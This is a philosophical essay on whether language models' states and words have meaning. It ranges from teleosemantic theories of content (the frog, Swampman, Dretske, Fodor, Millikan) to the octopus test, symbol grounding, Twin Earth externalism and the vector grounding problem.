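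Wu suggests that a system with only statistical encodings should do badly when a problem's content conflicts with the usual statistical patterns, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did. Wu does not claim this proves that the models lack content. Models have become far better at reasoning since those studies, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test also has limits, because people reason worse about unfamiliar material too, and nobody concludes from this that their thoughts lack content.

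Researchers can save complete copies of a network at many points in training and run experiments on them, which they can't do with an animal lineage. Sutter and colleagues did this with the largest Pythia model. Researchers can use such copies to find when a pattern begins to vary with the name of the person who receives the mango, and when it begins to affect the answer. Whether the pattern represents the person from then on depends on which theory of content is correct.

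## The frog and the fly: how a physical state could come to represent something

A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly and swallows it. It will often do the same to a small pellet tossed past it. It seems natural to say that the frog took the pellet for a fly, so that something in its brain represented a fly that wasn't there. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes this true without mentioning meaning. They use only such things as causes, probabilities and evolutionary history, because a theory that began with states that already meant something would face Wu's objection to Fodor.

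The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has the particular content it has. Someone could be sure that the frog represents something and still not know whether it represents flies, food or small dark things.

### What makes the frog's nerve fire

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts reported recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. McCulloch and Pitts had earlier described the brain as a network of switches. The team looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active, then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, meaning that changing everything else made little difference. Each fibre collected signals from many receptors across a patch of the retina and responded mostly to the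 pattern of light and dark within the patch, not to its brightness.

Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre in the frog's optic nerve. One type responded best to a small dark object that entered its patch of the visual field and moved about there. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but a moving pellet excites them too. Around a pond, small dark moving things are mostly insects, and insects are mostly food, so we can't tell from the recordings alone whether the activity represents small dark moving things, insects or food.

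### Information and error

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that content comes from information. On his account, a signal carries the information that F if the probability of F, given the signal, is 1. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, the ring carries the information that someone is at the door.

Dretske's rule leaves no room for mistakes. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* points out that if F is certain given the signal, the signal can never occur without F. Suppose a state in the frog's brain occurs a hundred times, 95 times because of a fly and five times because of a pellet. The probability of a fly is 0.95, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. But the probability of a fly or a pellet is 1, so the state does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, and it was right every time. Any apparent error widens the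 content to include whatever caused it, and so no longer counts as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would help in this case but not in general. A hare that runs from every rustle in the grass may be wrong 19 times out of 20, since running takes little effort and staying near a fox could get it killed. If the state that makes the hare run represents a predator, it does so even though there is usually no predator when the state occurs.

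Dretske's first answer was that content forms during a learning period. A teacher makes sure that a child applies "dog" only to dogs, and mistakes become possible once the lessons are over. Fodor objected that the child would also have called a fox a dog if one had wandered past during the lessons. The child's inner state was therefore already correlated with dogs or foxes, not just dogs, even though no fox happened to appear.

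Fodor's own proposal was *asymmetric dependence*. Someone may think "horse" on seeing a horse, and also on seeing a cow on a dark night. Cows cause the thought only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but better lighting could stop cows from causing it while horses still did. A symbol therefore means F if Fs cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because Fs do.

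The rule implies that the frog's state represents small dark moving things rather than flies. Flies make the frog snap only because they are small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things had no effect on the frog, flies wouldn't either, but the frog could lose its response to flies in particular and still snap at pellets. A pellet is also a small dark moving thing, so the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at one, a conclusion Fodor accepted.

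The horse example raises a different problem, which is circularity. Cows cause the thought only because horses do, and the obvious explanation is that the person mistakes cows for horses. But this explanation already assumes that the thought means "horse". Fodor replied that he needed the dependence only to exist, and could state it without mentioning meaning. That reply avoids the circularity, but it does not explain the dependence on which the whole theory rests.

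### What a state is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is a heart's function because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, which is part of why hearts exist today. The noise didn't help animals survive, so making it isn't a heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and, in his later work, Dretske based theories of content on functions of this kind, an approach now called *teleosemantics*. If evolution kept a state in the frog because it carried information about flies, then carrying that information is its function, even if it often fails to do so. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives an example from human vision. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex have the function of detecting edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion,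 they become active where there is no edge, and so they misrepresent what is on the page.

On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that *use* it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food and is in error when a pellet triggers it. The frog can represent food in this sense even though its eye can't distinguish food from pellets.

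Neander looked at what produces the state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports her view that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, which for a toad is something small, dark and moving. This is closer to how biologists describe the animal's vision. It also means that a toad whose eyes are working properly represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

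In Dretske's later theory, a state could also acquire a function through learning. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly and vomits will afterwards avoid butterflies with that wing pattern. An internal state that already responded to the pattern now controls what the bird does, and it gained this control because of what it indicated. The state can therefore have a function even if none of the bird's ancestors ever met a monarch.

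Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's internal state represents food or small dark things. Where nearly every small dark moving thing is food, a frog that catches such things leaves as many descendants as one that catches food. The problem resembles Quine's example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the properties explain different things. Being small and dark explains why the insect triggered the snap, and being nutritious explains why the frog lived to breed. That is true, but it doesn't settle which explanation determines what the state represents.

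Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if a theory of content is meant to help explain behaviour, philosophers have worried too much about exactly which content a state has. This is easy to accept for the frog, which may have nothing in it that corresponds to the difference between our words "food" and "small dark thing".

### Swampman

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised the best-known objection to theories that rely on history. In 1987, he imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, assembling an exact copy of it from other molecules. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on teleosemantic theories none of its states has a function or represents anything.

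Davidson wouldn't have called this an objection, since he thought Swampman couldn't mean anything by "house" without having learned the word from houses. Most people find this hard to believe when Swampman ducks under a branch just as Davidson would have.

Defenders of teleosemantics say that many ordinary properties depend on history. Only one of two identical burns may be a sunburn, because the sun caused only that one. But a doctor can treat the pain without knowing which burn the sun caused, whereas content is supposed to help explain behavior. People cite what someone believes about a branch to explain why they ducked. If Swampman has no beliefs but ducks in the same way for the same physical reasons, it isn't clear what Davidson's belief adds to the explanation of why Davidson ducks.

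In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea offered an answer that combines several of these ideas. On his account, an inner state represents something if it has a useful relation to that thing, such as correlation or, in some cases, similarity of structure, and the system uses that relation to perform its tasks. The tasks must be outcomes that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Content then explains why a system succeeds at what it does, not only why its body moves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this account to Swampman. Its states represent nothing when it first appears, but they can acquire content once Swampman starts to interact with things and learn from the results. This makes the original verdict easier to accept, though in the first minute Swampman still avoids the branch without representing it.

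### Training as a kind of selection

Training preserves some of a language model's inner states, although the model has no evolutionary ancestors. Suppose that, early in training, a pattern of activity happens to be slightly stronger in texts that mention Paris. If the pattern raises the probability of "Seine", and "Seine" does come next, backpropagation strengthens the connections responsible. After many such changes, the pattern is still there partly because it varied with mentions of Paris. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls this artificial selection, with low prediction error taking the place of survival.

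Training differs from natural selection in that a training run usually has no population of competing networks, and nothing reproduces. The procedure keeps adjusting one network, which is more like the bird learning about butterflies. This difference would matter to a theory that recognised only functions that come from natural selection, but Dretske and Shea also allowed functions that come from learning.

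It is harder to say what function training gives to a network's states. Suppose a web page lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a person who later rates the model's answers also believes this. Whether the answer "Canberra" counts as an error then depends on which function the states have.

| If the function is | "Canberra" is |
|---|---|
| to predict the text | a mistake, because "Sydney" comes next on the page |
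| to track the world | correct |
| to give answers that raters approve of | a mistake, because this rater expects "Sydney" |

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* starts with a simple case, the Word2Vec algorithm of 2013. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict words missing from a text, then uses some of the network's weights as a vector for each word. Unlike a modern language model, it gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence and gets no further training on feedback. Yet the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody labelled the words by sex or royalty.

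Training kept these vectors because they helped to predict neighbouring words. On the most cautious reading, the vector for "king" therefore represents which words tend to appear near "king". On a bolder reading, part of the vector represents being male, because the fact that kings are male helps to explain which words people put near "king". This is much the same choice as whether the frog's state represents small dark things or food. Mallory also has to settle what the vehicle of a representation is in such a network, and how far the intentions of an artefact's makers determine its function.

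### Predicting text or tracking the world

Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that predicting text can't give a model's states the function of representing the world. (The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued this in 2021 but later changed his position.) If no expression in a complicated invented language referred to anything, a model could still learn to continue texts in it very well, but plainly none of the model's states would be about the world.

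The example shows that a system can predict well without representing the world. It doesn't show that a model trained on English is such a system, because English texts have patterns that come from what people were writing about. On a theory that makes content depend on history, this difference could be the one that matters.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the case that it is. There are thousands of ways to report that a door is locked. A network could store each wording separately, but it would need far fewer weights if it had a state that tracked whether the door was locked and used that state to predict the rest of the text. Training therefore tends to favour states that track the situation the words describe. The whole network's immediate function is to predict the next token, but some of its states may do this by carrying information about something other than language. Coelho Mollo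 and Millière make this claim only for limited domains, and their best evidence comes from networks trained on records of board games.

This argument lacks a counterpart to the frog's need for food. A frog that catches a pellet goes hungry, so its ancestors' success depended on catching food and not just dark specks. Training on text exerts no corresponding pressure, as the flat-earth pamphlet shows. *Are language models rational?* (2024) therefore argues that the standard of correctness for a model's states is tied to the training data and not directly to the world. An accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text, but its states are not defective just because they are false.

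That is convincing about the model as a whole, but less so about every part of it. If the text has made clear that someone locked the door, the state that tracks the door is wrong when it registers "open", and the error is about a door rather than a word. But the state tracks doors in detective novels just as it does in news reports, so training on text seems to establish, at most, a function of tracking the situations that texts describe, whether or not they are real.

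In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière added that if training does give a model's states content, that content may be "alien" and not match human concepts. A state could track something that matters for prediction but has no English word. Asking whether it means "door" or "the word *door*" would then be like asking whether the frog's state means "insect" or "food".

### What feedback adds

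Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simplified case in which judges read pairs of answers and mark the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. A training procedure then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judges preferred. States that carry information about Australia now last because they help the model answer correctly about Australia. Whether an answer succeeds depends on what Australia is like. When the model makes a mistake, its states still have the same function, as a frog's do when it catches a pellet instead of a fly.

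Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as minor as training on feedback should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Models were already impressive before anyone trained them this way, and their impressive output is what raised the question of meaning in the first place. In the revised version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning is separate from ability, since simple animals have states with content and a very capable system might have none. The reply is fair, because an account of content needs training to supply a standard that the states can meet or fail to meet, and a short procedure can do that.

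The more serious worry is that the judges reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. A judge who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that feedback redirects those states toward human beliefs. On this view, the model can still be competent about matters in the world, and even understand them, without representing the world directly.

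The beliefs of the judges who rate a model's answers depend on the world to some extent. If the judges look things up and are usually right, the truth of an answer is part of the reason training rewards it, but not if they go by how confident and polite it sounds. Feedback can be of either kind, so the content a model gains from it would vary from subject to subject.

Automatic checks make the connection less dependent on opinion. When a model writes code during training and the code is run, mistaken code fails its tests whatever anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that control robots. Developers train these systems on images, instructions and movements together, and some of the systems' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that work. These cases are closer to the frog's, although a person still decides what counts as working.

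Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach. In Cojocariu's view, living organisms connect language to the world by encountering things that matter to them, and no selection process in a text-trained model could replace this.

### Two identical models

In a version of Swampman for language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new network whose random weights happen, by an extraordinary coincidence, to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two networks produce the same probabilities for every text. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, representation depends on a network's history, so only the trained network represents anything. No process selected the other network's states, and there is no fact about which of its outputs are successes. A little further training would begin to give the untrained network content.

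This is harder to accept than the verdict about Swampman. Researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat any experiment on it, and they would get the same results for both networks. If content depends on history in this way, researchers cannot establish that a network has content by testing it, unless they also know about its training.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes defining functions without reference to history. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a part of the system has a function if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows how the part works. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. Theirs did because minerals in it formed plate-like structures that resist cracking. Forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though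 the builders didn't know the structures existed. Similarly, a state in a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions may have the function of carrying information about Australia, whatever happened in training.

The proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its present job. On this view, the accidental network would have content as soon as someone used it for a task. Deployment functions allow for error, but the content they provide is derived from people's purposes, just as the drinks machine that went to Panama got its content from its owners' purposes.

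### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Although Grindrod doubts that a model's inner states represent the world, he thinks its *words* can still mean something. He relies on Millikan's account of language, in which words have functions of their own. People keep using a word in a certain way because doing so is useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of a plain statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief, which it does by corresponding to some state of affairs. A particular statement has this function because it belongs to a line of copies that people have kept going because they give hearers true beliefs. It can therefore have the function even if it fails, and even if nothing in the speaker's mind accompanies it.

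If an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", the marks mean nothing, because the words' past use played no part in producing them. A language model produces the same sentence because its training made it sensitive to how people had used those words. Grindrod concludes that the model's output is meaningful in the way an ordinary speaker's is. He reaches a similar result from Gareth Evans's theory of names, which says that people can use a name by relying on others who knew the person it names.

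Grindrod has to exclude from meaningful use a much simpler program, one that always picks the word that most often follows the previous one. He says its analysis is too shallow to capture why people used the word. Yet it writes "York" after "New" because people have talked about New York, so past usage explains its output too. The program seems to differ from a language model only in degree, and it isn't obvious where meaningful use begins.

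Grindrod's argument also does little to support or undermine the computational theory of mind. That theory requires inner states with content, and Grindrod argues that a system might use language meaningfully without having any.

### Being wrong and finding out

Teleosemantics explains how a frog can be wrong about a pellet, but it doesn't explain how the frog could detect its mistake. A frog that kept snapping at pellets would misrepresent every one of them. Bickhard treated a system's ability to detect its own errors as part of representation. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, treats that ability as separate and argues that a system can have content without it. Reynolds accepts that the arguments of Mallory and of Coelho Mollo and Millière can establish genuine, though limited, content in language models.

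A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" using a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would reveal a fault. A language model might produce the same sentence because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence has the same content and truth conditions in both cases, but only in the laboratory could the actual amount of lead change the amount reported.

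Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair new errors *corrective control*. It belongs to a whole arrangement, which may include a model, its tools and the people who check its work. The arrangement has to receive information about the facts and register a mismatch that is specific enough to act on. The check mustn't repeat the original error, and the output has to change in time. A thermometer with an independent monitor that correctly reports a fault still lacks corrective control if everyone ignores the alarm.

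Training can pass on the effects of corrections that people made earlier, such as those in a scientific literature. A model trained on propaganda inherits equally lasting patterns, but they come from what persuaded an audience. What a reward corrects for also depends on whether it comes from a rater or a proof checker. If raters like agreement, a model may learn to track their preferences very accurately while its statements become less true.

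Because the weights are fixed after training, new facts have to reach the system in some other way. A search tool can supply a recent record, but it doesn't help with a question that depends on measuring something in a particular patient. Reynolds proposes testing this by giving a model a search tool and a measuring tool, and checking whether each improves only the medical answers that depend on it. A user can also correct a model during a conversation, and the model may then answer correctly until the conversation ends. The correction carries over to the next conversation only if something saves it and loads it again.

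## The octopus on the cable: whether text alone can connect words to the world

Unlike a frog, which sees real flies, a model trained on text alone receives only what people have put into words. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that no such system could learn what words mean. They illustrated the argument with a story about an octopus.

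### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to most of A's messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

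This works for everyday chat. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B has often said such things. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus has never come across a similar exchange, so it has nothing useful to send.

The argument behind the story depends on some definitions. *Form* is anything observable about language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to get across, and it usually concerns something outside language, such as a bear. Bender and Koller define *meaning* as the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to convey intent i. To *understand* an expression is to work out i from e. The argument then runs roughly as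 follows:

1. Learning meaning requires learning which expressions go with which intents.
2. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents.
3. A system can't learn how two kinds of thing are related if it only ever receives one of them.
4. So a model trained only on form can't learn meaning.

The third line is questionable because the form of a text carries traces of what the text is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for related things close together. A learner could pick up a good deal about the world from such patterns. Bender and Koller can answer that this is still knowledge of patterns, and that the octopus cannot learn from the patterns that they concern coconuts and bears.

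The story also contains two separate claims. The first is a prediction that hard questions will expose a system that has learned only from form. The second is that such a system doesn't grasp meaning, however well it answers. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that the second claim follows from Bender and Koller's definition. On that definition, even an octopus that saved A from the bear would not have understood her.

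### How the prediction fared

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the prediction as the strong claim that complicated questions would *necessarily* reveal the octopus's shallow understanding. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were no help. By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, so they changed the story to one in which the islanders might never notice the octopus. Today's models routinely give sensible advice about bears, and they write working software.

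The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model has read survival manuals. Anyone who defends the prediction by pointing to this difference has to accept that the octopus failed because it had too little text, rather than because it had only text. Many current models also learn from images, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. But some of the models that did well in 2023 had learned only from text and people's ratings of their answers.

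*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), an early reply, argued that whether text is enough for understanding depends on what "understanding" means. Text is clearly enough for learning how a language is structured, but not for acting in the world, which takes motor skills. The paper also argued that the octopus is an odd stand-in for a network that starts with random weights, because an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and a wish to take part.

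The prediction has failed, at least for the kind of questions Bender and Koller had in mind. This failure doesn't affect their claim about meaning, since no answer could have refuted it.

### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad presented an older version of the claim in 1990 as the *symbol grounding problem*. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word the learner looks up leads only to more words, never to the things those words refer to.

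This resembles the Chinese room, but Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything apart from people's interpretations. He thought the problem had a solution. A system could learn to recognise some kinds of thing through its senses, attach symbols to them, and combine those symbols to give meaning to other symbols. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and will then recognise the first zebra they see.

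In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad estimates that about 1,000 words learned directly would be enough to define every other word in a dictionary. "Apple" is directly grounded for anyone who can recognise and handle apples. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, but in Harnad's view only because their own experiences already ground many of their words. A model trained on text has no directly grounded words to start from, so Harnad concludes that its words are grounded for its readers but not for the model.

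So Harnad's test for whether a word is grounded is a practical ability. Hilary Putnam gave one of the main reasons to doubt that reference requires any such ability.

### Twin Earth and the chain of use

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have the same experiences of what they call "water" and would say the same things about it. Yet her word would refer to H<sub>2</sub>O and her double's to XYZ. If the woman travelled to Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", she would be mistaken, though she couldn't tell.

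The two women differ only in what surrounds them and in what their communities have used the word for. *Externalism* is the view that such outside facts help determine what words and thoughts are about. Putnam added that most people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have still said something false, because they use "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

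The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A speaker at the far end of this chain still refers to the person who was named, even if everything the speaker believes about that person is wrong.

Externalism is awkward for the view that computation alone fixes content, because the two women could be carrying out exactly the same computations. To that extent it supports Bender and Koller, who also hold that form doesn't determine what words are about. But what goes on inside a person's head doesn't determine it either, so a language model isn't worse off than a person merely because its inner workings don't determine what its words refer to.

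In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever conclude that looking for reference in a network's internal computations is "wrong-headed through and through". This goes too far, because inner structure may be necessary for reference even though Twin Earth shows that it isn't sufficient. Most people would deny that a parrot squawking "Napoleon" is talking about Napoleon, even if it learned the sound from people who were. The difference must lie in something about how speakers use a name.

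### Whether a model can join the chain

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies externalism to language models through the case of Luke, a logic student. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he proved arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Yet he has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is true of Gödel instead.

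Now suppose that a language model trained on the same sentence produces it. Like Luke, the model has no experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people have used the words in the model's training data to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the words refer to even for a user who has no access to it. Whether the model can refer to Peano then depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

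Members of the community have to draw suitable inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This requirement seems a weak reason to exclude the model, because inferences connect words with other words, which is what language models are best at.

Intentions are a harder problem. Using a name can't require intending to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because then Luke would be referring to Gödel. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that someone can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. So externalism removes the need for knowledge but not the need for an intention. Kripke said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same individual as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. A model normally keeps using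 "Peano" for Peano, though it is disputed whether this consistency amounts to an intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the *model* refers to anything. The distinction matters because a word's reference need not depend on what printed it.

### Libraries and librarians

A photocopied page of a Shakespeare biography is about Shakespeare, though nobody thinks the photocopier has thoughts about him. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the suggestion that language models are like the photocopier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls the models a "cultural technology", a means of passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call *bibliotechnism*, on which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and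 their words have only *derivative* meaning. Words have *basic* meaning when a being with such states produces them directly, as the biographer did. They have derivative meaning when they are causally connected in a suitable way to words that already had meaning.

The obvious difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with a simple program that copies single words at random from its data. Each "Shakespeare" it prints still refers to Shakespeare, as a photocopy of the name would. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole has no meaning, because the words are in that order only by chance.

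They then consider a program that takes a sentence and swaps its names for others. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something, even though no person ever thought it. The program reliably preserves grammar, and the new sentence inherits its structure from the original and its name from another source. A rough test of whether a feature has carried over in this way is whether the output would have it if the data did and lack it if the data didn't. On this account, a language model's new sentences can be meaningful even though the model means nothing by them.

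New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model writes a program for a user, calls one part of it Marlowe, and later warns that Marlowe fails on empty files. Its training text never uses "Marlowe" for that piece of code, so the model has no original reference to inherit. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the user supplies the reference, or that the model has copied the general human practice of naming things. Lederman and Mahowald think these additions make the view more complicated, and worse at predicting what a model will do, than the hypothesis that the model intends to use the name for that code. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore count new names as some evidence that models have such states. Those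 who, like Searle, think behaviour can be explained this way even when there is no mind behind it should give this evidence little weight.

The comparison with photocopies limits what Mandelkern and Linzen's argument can show about minds. A reader who takes "Peano" in a model's answer to be a brand of piano has misread it, so the word's reference doesn't depend on that reader. Its reference is therefore more stable than the meaning of the states in the drinks machine that went to Panama, which changed with its owners' wishes. But the reference of a photocopied "Peano" is just as stable. If a model has content of its own, that content must be in the states that produce the words, and the history of the words alone can't show that it is there.

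### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about those inner states. A language model computes with vectors instead of symbols, but a vector seems no better connected to dogs than the word "dog" is. They call this the *vector grounding problem*. They also found that researchers used "grounding" to mean at least five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
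|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a dog |
| Relational | other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because each of the other four connects one representation to another. A remembered image of a dog needs something to make it about dogs, just as a word or a database entry does. On their reading, Harnad's own solution ties symbols to sensory representations without explaining what ties those representations to the world. Words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

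The relations a model learns from text can still be rich. In one experiment, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue that computers mix to make them. It could then give suitable amounts for other colour words, so its training text had evidently taught it how colours are related. But something besides the pattern of relations must make it a pattern of colours, because the same distances that hold between three colours might also hold between three towns on a road, just as the strings about Moby fitted numbers as well as whales.

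Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that, to be about a thing, a state must carry information about it and have the function of doing so. They think training on feedback can give a state that function. The information can arrive indirectly. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in the same chain of testimony. They also suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt can give a model's states a temporary function, which lasts only for that exchange and requires no change to the weights. For example, after a prompt lists a few colour words with their numbers, the model's next answer is right or wrong depending on the colour.

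Harnad would reply that people who learn about uranium from books already have words they learned directly, such as "metal" and "heavy". The example shows that *some* of a thinker's concepts can depend entirely on testimony, but not that all of them could. Unlike the dictionary's circular definitions, though, a model's chain of testimony ends with people who have handled metal. The disagreement is over whether the chain has to end inside the system itself. Harnad thinks it does, because otherwise the words mean nothing to that system. Cojocariu agrees that the model's link to the world is borrowed, and says this is true of the feedback too, since human raters supply the link there. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that depending on other people explains how a state came to have its content and doesn't show that it has none. This seems right, but their case then relies heavily on the claim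 about function, and so on how closely the feedback follows the facts.

### Referential profiles

Talk of links and chains also leaves out how a system uses a name. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects that philosophers too often picture reference as a single line from a word to a thing. A chain of use may connect "Paris" to Paris, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, or how it brings up the museums in one conversation and the peace treaty in another.

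Rhee proposes that a speaker refers to something through a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together pick it out. People judge that someone is talking about Paris from how that person answers questions, draws distinctions and accepts corrections, since they can't inspect each other's minds for a link to the city. In a language model, a profile would have to be spread over many weights and patterns of activity and overlap with other profiles. The surrounding text would bring out the relevant part. Rhee concludes that models may have a limited form of reference without perception or understanding, derived from human practice and passed on through language.

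This is a useful addition because it gives researchers something to look for inside a model. It can't replace the chain of use, though, and Rhee doesn't intend it to. The two women on Earth and Twin Earth might have the same profile for "water" even though their words refer to different liquids. Rhee's point about how people judge that others refer is also weaker than it looks, because evidence that someone refers to Paris need not be what makes them refer to it. The octopus could acquire an excellent profile for "coconut" from enough messages, but Bender and Koller would be no more inclined to say that it knew what a coconut was.

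### What images, bodies and tools add

Models trained only on text and models trained only on images organise things in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison of 12 text models with 14 image models, in which a simple linear map could match the vectors of one kind to those of the other. The match improved as the models grew. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes such results to show that text alone can carry "implicit grounding", and that the octopus had more information about the world than the story suggests.

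The results show that text preserves a lot of the structure of the visible world. But to find such a map, researchers normally need some examples of words and images that belong together, and the octopus has none. Harnad could welcome this, because if a few labelled pictures are enough to line up everything else, then words need only a small number of direct connections to the world, much as he said.

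Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that adding pictures is enough for reference. Their example is CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to make the vectors of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs different. CLIP connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, which is a modest kind of sensorimotor grounding. But it was trained only to match files with other files, and they see nothing in this that would give its states the function of tracking dogs. This seems harsh, because captions usually say what is in the picture, so a state that tracks dogs helps with the matching, just as a state that tracks a locked door helps with predicting a story. If training can give the door-tracking state a function, it could presumably do the same for the dog-tracking state.

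Coelho Mollo and Millière support their view with a thought experiment. Implants called *sensorigraphs* record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience, as a language model predicts the next token. Its word for "football" would be tied to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But the network would have received only recordings of other people's interactions with the world. If learning from records prevents a system's words from referring to things, then this network's words don't refer either, however rich the records are. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

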